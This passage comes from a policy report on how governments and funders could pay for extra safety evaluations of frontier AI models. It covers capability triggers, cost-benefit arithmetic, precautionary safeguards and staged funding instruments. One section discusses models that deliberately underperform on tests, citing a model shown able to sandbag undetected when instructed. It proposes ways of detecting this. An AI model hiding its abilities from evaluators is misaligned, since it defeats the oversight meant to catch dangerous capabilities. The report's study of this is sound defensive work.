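| EU code of practice | Light tests, monitoring, incidents, changes to the model or its use, elapsed time | Mostly set by the developer; six months for updates on the most capable models | Broader, deeper or full assessment | Developer | "Appropriate" staff, money and compute, with no amount |

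Every rule in the table requires more work after a trigger, but none provides a fund to pay for it. A large developer may have more trouble keeping staff on this work than paying for it. It already has the model, the computers and a testing team, and it can move people from other projects. But those people have other work, and if a manager wants them elsewhere as a release approaches, a promise of "sufficient" resources gives them little basis for objecting.

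The gap is more serious for outside evaluators. These rules don't give AISI or CAISI a larger budget when a company announces that it can't rule out a critical capability, even though that is when a second opinion would be most valuable. Under Anthropic's policy, a full external review involves reading the entire Risk Report, assessing its reasoning and publishing comments within 30 days of receiving it. The policy sets out who may do this work but not who pays them.

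A government or foundation could try to fill the gap by offering a grant whenever one of the companies' triggers was met, but it would have trouble knowing when to pay. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it difficult to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept a commitment. The scores measure companies' written policies, which may differ from their practice, and of the three policies described here, only OpenAI's has not changed since.

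In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' updated frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. A funder can't tie payments to a model becoming "significantly more capable" if only the developer can say when that happens. The funder would have to define its own trigger, using something it could observe or require the developer to report.

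## Which capability thresholds should trigger extra work?

If a funder sets a trigger too low, safe models will cause false alarms, and the funder will pay for in-depth evaluations that find nothing. Setting it too high risks a miss, where a dangerous model scores below the trigger and nobody looks further. Moving the trigger reduces one error but increases the other, and Brundage and colleagues point out that people differ over which they would rather tolerate.

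The usual way to choose between them is the cost-loss model. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to deciding whether a person should check an AI system's answer. If the answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, a check is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss from a faulty answer, but not when it costs 40%. For safety evaluations, the rule is to pay for an in-depth evaluation when

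probability that the model is dangerous > cost of the evaluation ÷ cost of a miss

With a $1 million evaluation and a $100 million miss, the funder should pay whenever the probability is above 1%.

This rule is a simple case of a value-of-information calculation, which estimates how much better a decision will turn out, on average, if the decision-maker sees a test result first. A test is worth buying if that improvement is worth more than the test costs. If no possible result would change the decision, the test has no value for it.

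Engineers can do this calculation before they have the results. For example, *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) calculates the expected total cost of each possible warning threshold, accounting for future readings. The best threshold varied between sensors.

### Forty models, two of them dangerous

Suppose developers produce 40 frontier models a year, and 2 of them are dangerous. Screening costs $50,000 per model and an in-depth evaluation costs $1 million. The screening test catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones.

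Screening all 40 models costs $2 million. On average, 1.8 of the 2 dangerous models and 7.6 of the 38 safe ones set off the trigger, so the funder pays for 9.4 in-depth evaluations. The total cost is $11.4 million a year, and the funder misses an average of one dangerous model every five years.

If the funder skips screening and evaluates all 40 models in depth, it spends $40 million and misses none. The extra $28.6 million avoids 0.2 misses. If these were the only two choices, evaluating every model in depth would be worthwhile only if a miss cost more than about $143 million.

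The funder could also lower the trigger. If the screening test then catches 98% of dangerous models but clears only 60% of safe ones, the total cost rises to $19.2 million a year and misses fall to 0.04.

| Policy | In-depth evaluations a year | Cost a year | Misses a year | Cost per further miss avoided, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 0 | $0 | 2 | |
| Higher trigger | 9.4 | $11.4 million | 0.2 | $6.3 million |
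| Lower trigger | 17.2 | $19.2 million | 0.04 | About $49 million |
| Evaluate all 40 in depth | 40 | $40 million | 0 | About $521 million |

The lower trigger avoids most of the remaining misses and costs much less than evaluating everything. It is the best choice if a miss costs between $49 million and about $521 million. Evaluating everything is worth the money only if a miss costs more than that.

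The true cost of missing a dangerous model is hard to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition of catastrophic risk in Californian and New York law, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. If every missed model led to a billion-dollar disaster, the funder should evaluate all 40 models. If one in ten did, a miss would cost $100 million on average and the lower trigger would be best. If one in fifty did, the average would be $20 million and the higher trigger would be enough.

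The funder could also buy a better screening test. A test that caught 98% of dangerous models and still cleared 80% of safe ones would miss no more dangerous models than the lower trigger does, with about half as many false alarms. The lower trigger would be cheaper only if the new test cost more than $240,000 per model, nearly five times the original price.

Making a test longer is often a poor way to improve it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that might produce harmful output on either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that it is the more harmful kind fall by less than a quarter. Now suppose a skilled attack works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack cuts the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would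 take about 4,400 of them with no harmful output. But if the attack works equally often on both kinds of model, the evaluator can't use its result to tell them apart.

### Dropping the assumptions

The example's most important assumption is that an in-depth evaluation always detects a dangerous model. If it detects only 80% of the dangerous models examined, evaluating all 40 models still misses 0.4 dangerous models a year, compared with 0.56 under the higher trigger. Evaluating everything then costs $179 million per miss avoided, up from $143 million.

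In that case, the money would do more good if it were spent on improving the in-depth evaluations. Raising their catch rate from 80% to 90% would reduce misses under the higher trigger to 0.38, slightly fewer than if all 40 were evaluated at the 80% rate. Even if that doubled the price of each evaluation, it would add only $9.4 million, about a third of the $28.6 million that evaluating all 40 would add.

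False alarms may also cost more than the evaluation, because they can delay the release of safe models. If each delay costs $5 million, the lower trigger costs about $286 million for each further miss it avoids, instead of $49 million. The funder may not bear the cost of delays, but the developer will, and the developer will probably press for a higher trigger.

The number of dangerous models matters even more. If 10 of 40 models are dangerous, the higher trigger misses one a year, and evaluating every model costs only $23 million per miss avoided. A trigger that was sensible when few models were dangerous can therefore become too high as models improve and more of them are dangerous, even if the screening test works as well as before.

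The funder also wouldn't know the catch rates. If two dangerous models appeared each year, five years of testing would provide only ten cases, even if evaluators identified every one. A screening test that catches 90% of dangerous models would catch all ten about a third of the time, so the funder couldn't use a perfect record to distinguish it from a test that catches 98%. A funder should be suspicious of any scheme that depends on knowing the difference.

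### How large a safety margin?

A trigger has to be below the danger level to leave time for a response. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives three reasons it is hard to tell when a model has reached a capability threshold. The threshold may be abstract, evaluators can't test the whole dangerous activity for ethical or cost reasons, and they can't test continuously. Developers therefore look for test results that indicate a model is some distance below the threshold, measured in months or effective compute.

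If capability grows steadily, a funder can work out the margin from the time it needs:

trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(months between tests and response ÷ months for capability to double)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months. Evaluators test every six months, and an in-depth evaluation followed by new safeguards takes another two. Models could therefore improve for eight months, or two doublings, before the safeguards are ready, so the trigger should be set at a quarter of the danger level, or 10 hours. If the length doubles every three months, the trigger falls to about 6 hours. If poor elicitation reveals only half of a model's true ability, the trigger should also be halved.

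The formula doesn't protect against a sudden jump in capability, where a model goes from well below the trigger to above the danger level between two tests. Stelling and colleagues recommend margins partly because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. More frequent tests help if a capability grows gradually during training, but do little if it appears all at once.

A wide margin produces more false alarms. In the example, models will set off the trigger for about eight months before any is dangerous, and every in-depth evaluation in that period will be a false alarm by the funder's definition. Those evaluations can still be useful if they improve the estimate of where the danger level is. But if they keep showing only that models are between the trigger and the danger level, people may stop taking the trigger seriously.

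British nuclear regulation uses two risk thresholds instead of one. It treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI companies mostly set thresholds for capability and leave the acceptable risk vague. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

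Funders could use two thresholds even without precise numbers. Models below the lower one would need no further testing, and models above the upper one would need safeguards straight away. In-depth evaluations would go mainly to models in between, because their results are most likely to change the decision.

### Separate triggers for separate dangers

A single general capability score is a poor trigger for extra work on specific dangers. Brundage and colleagues note that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring badly on general tests. Anterola and colleagues also found that the best evidence differs between fields when they tried to write common thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

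#### Cyberattacks

They had the most success setting thresholds for cyberattacks. Their lowest threshold is met when a model completes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, using no more than 100 million tokens. Evaluators must choose the software and the number of attempts in advance. In the results they collected, Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 completed 2 and Claude Mythos Preview completed 6.

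To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, the rule only ever requires one success.

Evaluators can miss a capability if they run too few attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 10 attempts about 60% of the time, and evaluators would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success. Missing the capability may be much worse than having to run the extra attempts.

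Events in April 2026 show why a separate cyber trigger is needed. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability, added safeguards and limited some access. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the model triggered no formal step and any precautions were left to Anthropic's discretion.

#### Biology

Anterola and colleagues couldn't propose a working trigger for biology. They divide a biological attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each. Language models help most with information, while other stages depend on materials and practical skill. If those stages remain very unlikely to succeed, the whole attack does too, even with excellent information.

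They therefore want a trigger that responds to improvements in the practical stages. No existing test measures those stages well enough and is also widely validated and still hard for current models. They suggest asking experts to estimate the chance of success at each stage, and firing the trigger if AI raises the overall chance by more than a set factor, such as two.

However, a ratio can be misleading. When the stages multiply, tripling the chance of success at any stage triples the overall chance, whether the stage is practical or not. An increase from 1 in a million to 3 in a million has the same ratio as one from 10% to 30%. A funder should also set a trigger for the absolute chance, because otherwise a model could set off an expensive evaluation without making an attack at all likely.

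#### Automated AI research

For AI research, the proposed threshold is progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. This fits what all three leading companies have written. But three months at that pace would produce 15 months of ordinary progress before anyone could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. The threshold may work as a definition of danger, but a funder needs an earlier trigger, such as the length of software tasks that Anthropic used in its 2025 policy.

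Separate triggers also produce more false alarms. If a safe model has a 20% chance of setting off each of three triggers, and the results are independent, it has a 49% chance of setting off at least one. The funder can limit the cost by evaluating the model only in the field whose trigger it set off, and can choose a lower trigger in the field where it thinks missing a dangerous capability would do the most harm.

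### When every model passes

When every new model scores above the trigger, screening adds cost without ruling out any in-depth evaluations. In the example, the funder would pay $42 million for 40 screenings and 40 in-depth evaluations. Skipping the screenings would save $2 million.

A test can reach this point while models still have room to improve on it. On one version of the Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5.5 scored about 52% and human experts about 22%, according to Anterola and colleagues. Evaluators can still use that test to see whether the next model is better.

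A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. He recommends first deciding what result would persuade policymakers to act, then designing the test around it. This would help most with in-depth evaluations, since screening tests have to be cheap.

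Evaluators can also replace a test that has become too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. These flaws were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. The new test reduced the concern that Astra had relied on answers it had already seen, and it provided direct evidence that the model could create working attacks.

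This is harder in biology, where a replacement often involves people. In Anthropic's trials, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and participants with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Both results were below the warning level of 2 Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues warn that the trials were small and reported no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. A funder shouldn't release or withhold $1 million based on whether one such result is 1.97 or 2.

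### When a model may be hiding its ability

Failing a test does not suggest that a model is safe if it failed on purpose. Anterola and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for Opus 4.6's lower result, since recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The evidence for Astra is more direct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in tests without being detected when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, so the result shows that it can hide its capabilities, but not that it did so in its ordinary tests.

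Extra tests help very little against a model that can hide its ability from all of them. Kaur argues that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, all the results depend on that strategy, and combining them can't reveal more than the strategy does. If one of the two dangerous models in the example could fool every test, evaluating all 40 models in depth would still miss one a year.

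*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recommends using game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what others do, to examine safety claims based on a model's test results. Evaluators can start by asking whether a dangerous model trying to pass would have produced the same result. If so, a low score shouldn't be a reason to stop testing.

A funder could therefore add a second trigger for signs that a model is hiding capabilities, such as scores that fall unexpectedly between models, or much better performance after a little fine-tuning. It could also pay evaluators to instruct a capable model to underperform and check whether their screening test detects it. If the test doesn't, lowering the trigger threshold won't help, and the evaluators will need a different method, possibly one that uses the model's internals.

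### Safeguards before proof

When evaluators can't rule out that a model is dangerous, the developer can apply the safeguards it would use for a dangerous model. This is called precautionary classification, and it can make an in-depth evaluation unnecessary.

In the example, putting safeguards on all 9.4 models that set off the higher trigger, without evaluating them, would save $9.4 million, but 7.6 of those models would be safe and not need the safeguards. Evaluations would therefore save money only if the safeguards cost more than about $1.2 million per safe model. This assumes that the safeguards work and that a dangerous model would get the same ones after an evaluation.

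The cost could easily be higher for a popular model. OpenAI's safety overview says that monitoring Astra has a "significant compute cost". Safeguards also interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defense. But a developer can often apply safeguards sooner than it can finish a study, and that speed may matter more than the price.

#### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not ruled out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it provisionally treated the model as having crossed that threshold. The uplift figure of 1.82 was worrying, but it came from a small trial and was below Anthropic's warning level.

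The argument for this decision is that the uncertainty was real and waiting for proof would have left the model less protected. But the decision also made it less urgent to find a clear answer. Anthropic kept the classification for later models, and in April 2026, after almost a year of precautionary protections, it still found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 crossed the threshold.

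#### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classified the agent as High for biology and chemistry, although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model across it.

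The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, but all the models, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score. The agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert on questions about repairing laboratory protocols. Outside testers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5.

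OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. The experts thought the model could help graduate students and researchers a great deal, but that beginners would still need laboratory skills and judgement. It also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

A laboratory trial would have been better evidence, but its results would have come too late. Active Site's trial was already under way that July, and its results weren't published until the following February. It found no significant advantage on the core tasks, which could mean that OpenAI's decision was a false alarm. However, the trial didn't rule out a substantial benefit, and it didn't test ChatGPT agent.

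OpenAI's Boaz Barak said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence. But a critic argued in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI's security standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. If nobody outside the company can check the safeguards, a precautionary classification may reassure people more than it should.

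The classification also tends to persist. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary label and explained it in almost the same words. This is consistent, because a more capable model shouldn't automatically get weaker protection. But if every later model receives the label anyway, testing only whether a model warrants it has little value. Evaluators would learn more by testing whether the model has reached the next threshold.

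#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied safeguards to Astra while it was still testing whether the model had reached the Critical level for cyber. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's network access and monitored its use. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

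This is the strongest of the three approaches because the temporary protections gave OpenAI time to find out what Astra could do. OpenAI could still use the tests to decide which abilities to restrict and who should have access to them. The drawback is that it had to carry out both responses. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it expected the safeguards to cause more friction for users than it ultimately wanted. A smaller developer might not have the resources to do this, and an outside funder couldn't impose the temporary protections itself.

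### What to test after taking precautions

When developers add safeguards as a precaution, some of the testing shifts from the model's abilities to those safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around Astra's restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other safeguards may stop some of the remaining 8.5%, but evaluators need to test whether they do.

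*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing a model before and after the developer adds safeguards. If the unprotected model is dangerous and the protected one refuses reliably, the developer may be able to offer the protected version through a controlled interface. If both versions help with dangerous requests, the developer needs stronger safeguards before any release. Testing only the protected version can't show how much damage the model would do if its safeguards failed.

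Toh and Jain propose a rule that would give developers a reason to keep testing. If a developer hasn't demonstrated that a system is safe, the system could move provisionally into the next, more restricted access tier until the developer supplies the evidence. The developer would have to weigh the cost of testing against the cost of the restrictions. This could work well when tests can produce a negative result, but less well in biology, where even a large trial may leave the answer uncertain.

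Precautions are much weaker for open-weight models, because a developer can't monitor, restrict or take back a model once people have downloaded it. The funder should therefore set a lower capability threshold for these models and finish the in-depth evaluation before release.

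## How can money be released in stages?

A funder that has chosen a trigger still needs a way to hold money back and pay it out later. Governments and foundations already use several, mostly outside AI.

| Instrument | Who holds the money | What releases it | What happens to the unspent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone payments | The funder | The recipient finishes an agreed piece of work | The funder keeps it |
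| Contingency reserve | The funder, or a finance office above the evaluator | A stated event, or a senior official's decision | It carries over, goes to other uses or returns to the treasury, depending on the rules |
| Framework contract | The buyer | The buyer places an order on terms agreed in advance | The buyer keeps it, apart from any guaranteed minimum |
| Repayable advance | A lending fund, then the borrower | Approval of the project, and often milestones | The borrower owes nothing on money it never received |
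| Purchase by another agency | The agency that wants the work | An order from that agency | It goes back to the buying agency |
| Successive grant rounds | A foundation or public grant-maker | A call for proposals and a choice among the applicants | It stays in the fund for a later round |

### Paying for progress or paying for danger

Milestone payments are the most familiar way to release money in stages. An evaluator might receive one payment to design a biology test, another once the test works on existing models, and a third to run it on new ones.

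The US Technology Modernization Fund, the source of CAISI's loan, pays in stages. An official explained in Nextgov's *Agencies Can’t Dine and Dash on Technology Modernization Fund, Official Says* (2018) that an agency with a $10 million award gets a little for each short phase of work, and might not get the next payment if it misses its milestones. The fund's *Our investments* lists a current award of $28.4 million to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which will spend some of it on facilities to build and test AI models for nuclear security. The project began in December 2025, and by March 2026 the fund had not transferred any of the money.

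Funders can also build an institution in stages. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes expanding CAISI over about 18 months, starting with borrowed government computers and ending with its own highly secure facility. Congress would authorise the centre for five years with specific milestones, and government auditors would review it after three. The memo recommends starting to plan the secure facility immediately because it would take so long to build. A funder that waited for an alarming model before paying for the facility would not have it in time to test that model.

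Milestones suit this kind of development work but are a poor way to pay for urgent evaluations. They release money when the recipient has made progress, but an evaluator needs extra money when a model looks dangerous, regardless of how its last project went. A funder could therefore use milestones to pay for developing a test and a capability trigger to pay for using it.

### CAISI's $10 million loan

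CAISI's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund is the best-documented case of staged public money for AI evaluation. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the fund, announced the loan in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) in July 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute.

The U.S. Code's *Establishment of Technology Modernization Fund and Board* generally requires the fund to pay for modernization projects in instalments tied to measurable milestones, unless GSA documents a compelling reason not to. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Funding & repayment* (2024), the rules in force when the loan began, also requires a board vote on each further instalment. If a project is in trouble, the board can ask GSA to withhold the next instalment. Agencies can keep the money they have received until they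 spend it, even after the financial year ends.

By April 2026, the instalments no longer limited CAISI's spending. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* shows that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had received the full $10 million but had committed only $6.2 million of it to contracts or other spending. The record doesn't list the project's milestones, so outsiders can't tell whether NIST met them early or the fund applied them loosely.

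The record lists repayment as 20% but doesn't give the total that NIST agreed to repay. The 2024 rules allowed agencies to propose repaying 50%, 75% or all of a loan. If the 20% is a share of the agreed total, NIST had repaid $1 million if it agreed to repay half the loan and $2 million if it agreed to repay all of it. The rules also require a first payment within 12 months of each instalment, roughly even payments after that, and full settlement within five years. One of five equal payments would be 20%, so NIST seems to be on the standard schedule.

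Those repayments have to come out of existing budgets, because the rules forbid agencies from planning to repay by requesting a larger overall budget. If NIST charged them all to CAISI, payments of $1 million to $2 million a year would take 10% to 20% of CAISI's regular $10 million. NIST can use other accounts that support information technology, so CAISI may not bear the whole cost. But NIST can't just refuse to pay, because the law lets GSA take the money if an agency is more than 90 days late at the end of its repayment period.

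A loan makes most sense when the project will save money. In theory, an agency that replaces an expensive old computer system can repay the loan from lower running costs. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, found that 24 of the fund's 68 unclassified projects were expected to save a combined $1.06 billion, and that by June 2025 they had saved $13.5 million. Most of the savings were due in 2027 or later, but four of the six completed projects that auditors could judge had missed their targets or were on course to miss them.

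Evaluations of dangerous capabilities don't reduce NIST's running costs, so repaying the loan means cutting something else. When the award was announced, Haley Stevens, a Democratic representative, welcomed the one-off money but said that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations" (FedScoop, *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*).

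Holding money back also exposes it to politics. Congress let the fund's authority to make new investments lapse in December 2025, which froze nearly $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September*. The authority later resumed, and a stopgap law extended it to 11 December 2026, as MeriTalk's *House Passes Stopgap Funding Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions* reports. If it lapses again, the fund can keep paying for projects already in progress but can't start new ones, and any money left after the last project finishes will go toward reducing the federal deficit. An evaluation reserve with an expiry date could lose its money in the same way, even if its triggers were well designed.

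The oversight is fairly cheap. The fund's programme office cost about $21.2 million from October 2018 to December 2024, roughly 2% of the $1.03 billion the fund had invested by mid-2025. A $10 million fund would probably spend a larger share on administration, because even a small board needs staff.

### Reserves and orders from other agencies

The Commerce Department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund is the closest thing CAISI has to a contingency reserve. IFP says it is typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and suggests using it to make one-off investments, add surge capacity or cover a gap until Congress provides more money. The department's leaders could, for example, use it to pay for a laboratory trial without waiting for a new appropriation.

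But this reserve isn't set aside for AI. CAISI would compete for it with the rest of the department, including the National Weather Service and the Census Bureau, and a model crossing a capability threshold wouldn't entitle CAISI to any of the money. As the fund's name suggests, it is also poorly suited to paying permanent salaries, so CAISI would still need another source of money for its standing capacity.

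Agencies can also buy evaluations from CAISI under the Economy Act, which lets one part of the federal government order work from another and pay what it costs. The buying agency holds the money until it places an order. If CAISI has not carried out or committed the work by the time the buyer's money expires, the unspent part goes back to the buyer, which usually can't use it for anything new.

Evaluations may soon have more buyers. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that directs the government to evaluate the cyber capabilities of frontier models before release. An agency that needs such results but has no testers of its own could order them from CAISI.

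IFP doubts that such orders would bring in enough money, and CAISI can't safely rely on them to hire permanent staff. Each buyer will pay only for tests of the dangers it is responsible for, so a danger that no agency is clearly responsible for may bring in no orders. IFP also mentions borrowing employees from other agencies without paying for them, which would at least provide some of the expertise that a short-term grant can't buy quickly.

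A framework contract deals with part of this problem. The buyer and supplier agree on prices, security rules and the type of work in advance, and the buyer then places "call-off" orders as needed. An institute could agree terms with a biology laboratory in January and order a four-week study in June, after a model sets off a trigger. This costs the buyer little in a year with few orders. But a laboratory with no guaranteed income has little reason to keep staff free, so the institute would probably have to pay a retainer as well.

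The EU's AI Office has relied on outside groups for some of its evaluation work, which donors have helped fund. Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, for tests of whether models manipulate people, which it was developing for a consortium working with the office. It gave another $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force on the same subject. Both grants were meant to produce results before the office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and Founders Pledge says the groups needed the money before then. A regulator with call-off contracts and a budget for them could have ordered the work itself, without depending on a donor to agree that it was urgent.

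### The AI Safety Fund keeps some money back

The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in late 2023, has moved from open grant rounds towards something more like a reserve. Its first round began in April 2024. Its second call for proposals closed in January 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, and the Forum named the winners that December.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who together received over $5 million, an average of more than $450,000 each. The projects include tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm and a study of whether AI helps people attack industrial control systems. The fund had earlier helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

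The Forum now plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". The two rounds must have used more than half of the original $10 million or so, which may leave only a few million dollars. That would be too little to fund most applicants in a third open round, but a few well-chosen projects could still develop a replacement for a test that has stopped working.

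However, a funder that reserves money for urgent work needs to decide what counts as urgent, and the announcement gives no test. It doesn't specify an event that would release the money, a deadline for deciding or a limit on funding for any one project. The Forum can respond to events nobody foresaw, but evaluators can't plan around money they don't know how to get.

The fund's history also shows that a reserve depends on whoever administers it. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, whose founding members had helped finance the fund, then took over between the second call for proposals and the awards.

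AISI has also awarded 20 "seed" grants of up to £200,000 each for research on the risks of AI across society, and plans later rounds with larger awards (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). Starting small lets AISI learn which projects work before it offers larger sums. But the funder decides when each round happens, and a dangerous model can appear between rounds.

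### What venture capital and small-business grants can teach

There is little research on staged funding for AI evaluations, but economists have studied it in business. *Optimal Investment, Staging, and the Monitoring of Venture Capital* (Paul Gompers, 1995) examined a random sample of 794 companies backed by venture capitalists, who invest in young firms in return for part ownership. These investors usually pay in stages and decide after each round whether to fund another.

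Gompers expected investors to check more often where managers could most easily waste money unnoticed, and the data supported this. Investors made their next funding decision sooner in industries that did more research and had fewer physical assets, such as buildings and machines, that investors could sell if the company failed. Companies that eventually went public also received more money and more rounds of funding than companies that failed.

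The study is evidence about when experienced funders find frequent reviews worth the trouble. It doesn't show that staging made companies succeed, because investors chose how often to pay and naturally kept paying the companies that were doing well. Frequent reviews seem worthwhile when developing a new dangerous-capability test, because most of the spending goes on research and an outsider would struggle to tell from the accounts whether that research was going well.

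*Financing Innovation* (Sabrina Howell, 2017) had a stronger design. Howell studied the US Department of Energy's two-phase grants to small businesses. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, so she could compare firms that just won a grant with similar firms that just missed one. A first-phase grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital, from 10% to 19%, and increased its patents and revenue.

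The second-phase grants were worth up to $1 million, but Howell found no similar effect on venture capital. This may be partly because more than a third of the first-phase winners didn't apply for the second phase, and some of the most promising had already found private investors. Howell concluded that the early grants helped mainly by paying for prototypes, which let firms find out whether their technology worked.

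NIST runs a similar scheme. It recently gave eight small businesses a total of $3.19 million in second-phase grants to build prototypes of technologies they had proposed in the first phase, including some in AI. An evaluation funder could do the same for new test methods, giving, say, ten groups £50,000 each to try out an idea and then paying two of them to build it. Howell's results suggest that the first payment could be the better value, but a public funder should be careful about cutting the second. The firms she studied could turn to private investors once they had a working prototype, whereas a new biology test has no comparable market and may never get beyond the prototype if public funding stops.

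Neither study helps much in deciding how to pay for tests of an alarming model. Venture capitalists stop paying when the news is bad, and they lose at most what they have invested. A safety funder has reason to pay more when the news about a model is bad, and the public suffers most of the harm if the funder stops too soon. Also, a start-up gets its next round by looking promising, while an evaluator paid from a reserve gets more money by making a model look dangerous.

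### A scheme for £10 million a year

Suppose a government gives a new evaluator £10 million a year, a sixth of AISI's planned budget, to test 20 frontier models. The budget runs from January to December and has three parts:

| Part | Sum a year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Standing capacity | £6 million | 20 staff at £250,000 each including overheads, £700,000 for screening, and £300,000 for retainers to laboratories and contractors |
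| Reserve | £3 million | In-depth evaluation of models that set off a trigger |
| New methods | £1 million | Prototypes of new tests, and studies that help evaluators interpret existing ones |

The reserve pays for up to three steps of work on any one model:

- The first £150,000 pays for longer runs and better elicitation. The evaluator can spend it immediately if the model scores ten points above the best earlier model in any field of danger, if its developer can't rule out that it has reached a capability threshold, or if it causes a serious incident.
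- The next £350,000 pays for expert red-teaming. The condition is that the first step either found a new dangerous ability or ended with the model's success rate still rising. Whoever approves the spending has five working days to object, and if they don't, the evaluator can go ahead.
- The last £700,000 pays for a study with human participants. The condition is that experts disagree about whether people could use the model's help, and that the answer would change the safeguards. The deadline is ten working days, but this time the evaluator needs explicit approval.

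The deadlines have different defaults because the steps have different costs. An unnecessary week or two of red-teaming is a tolerable mistake, so a slow official shouldn't be able to block it. Somebody should have to take responsibility for approving the largest payment.

The three steps together cap spending at £1.2 million per model, which stops the first alarm of the year from using up the reserve. A full laboratory trial like Active Site's would cost about £1.4 million, which exceeds the cap. The evaluator would pay for one from the methods budget instead, because its results would help interpret tests of many models. Until 1 October, the evaluator must also leave £500,000 in the reserve, enough to take one more model through the first two steps.

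At the end of the year, up to £1.5 million of the unspent reserve carries over, and anything above that goes to new methods. None of it can go to permanent salaries, since the money may not be available the next year. The evaluator would have a reason to raise an unwarranted alarm late in the year if it lost all its unspent money, and a reason to ignore a real alarm if it could spend that money freely. The carry-over rule weakens both incentives but doesn't remove them, because some researchers would still rather develop new tests than run old ones. A public body would probably also need its finance ministry's permission to carry money over.

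#### A quiet year and an alarming one

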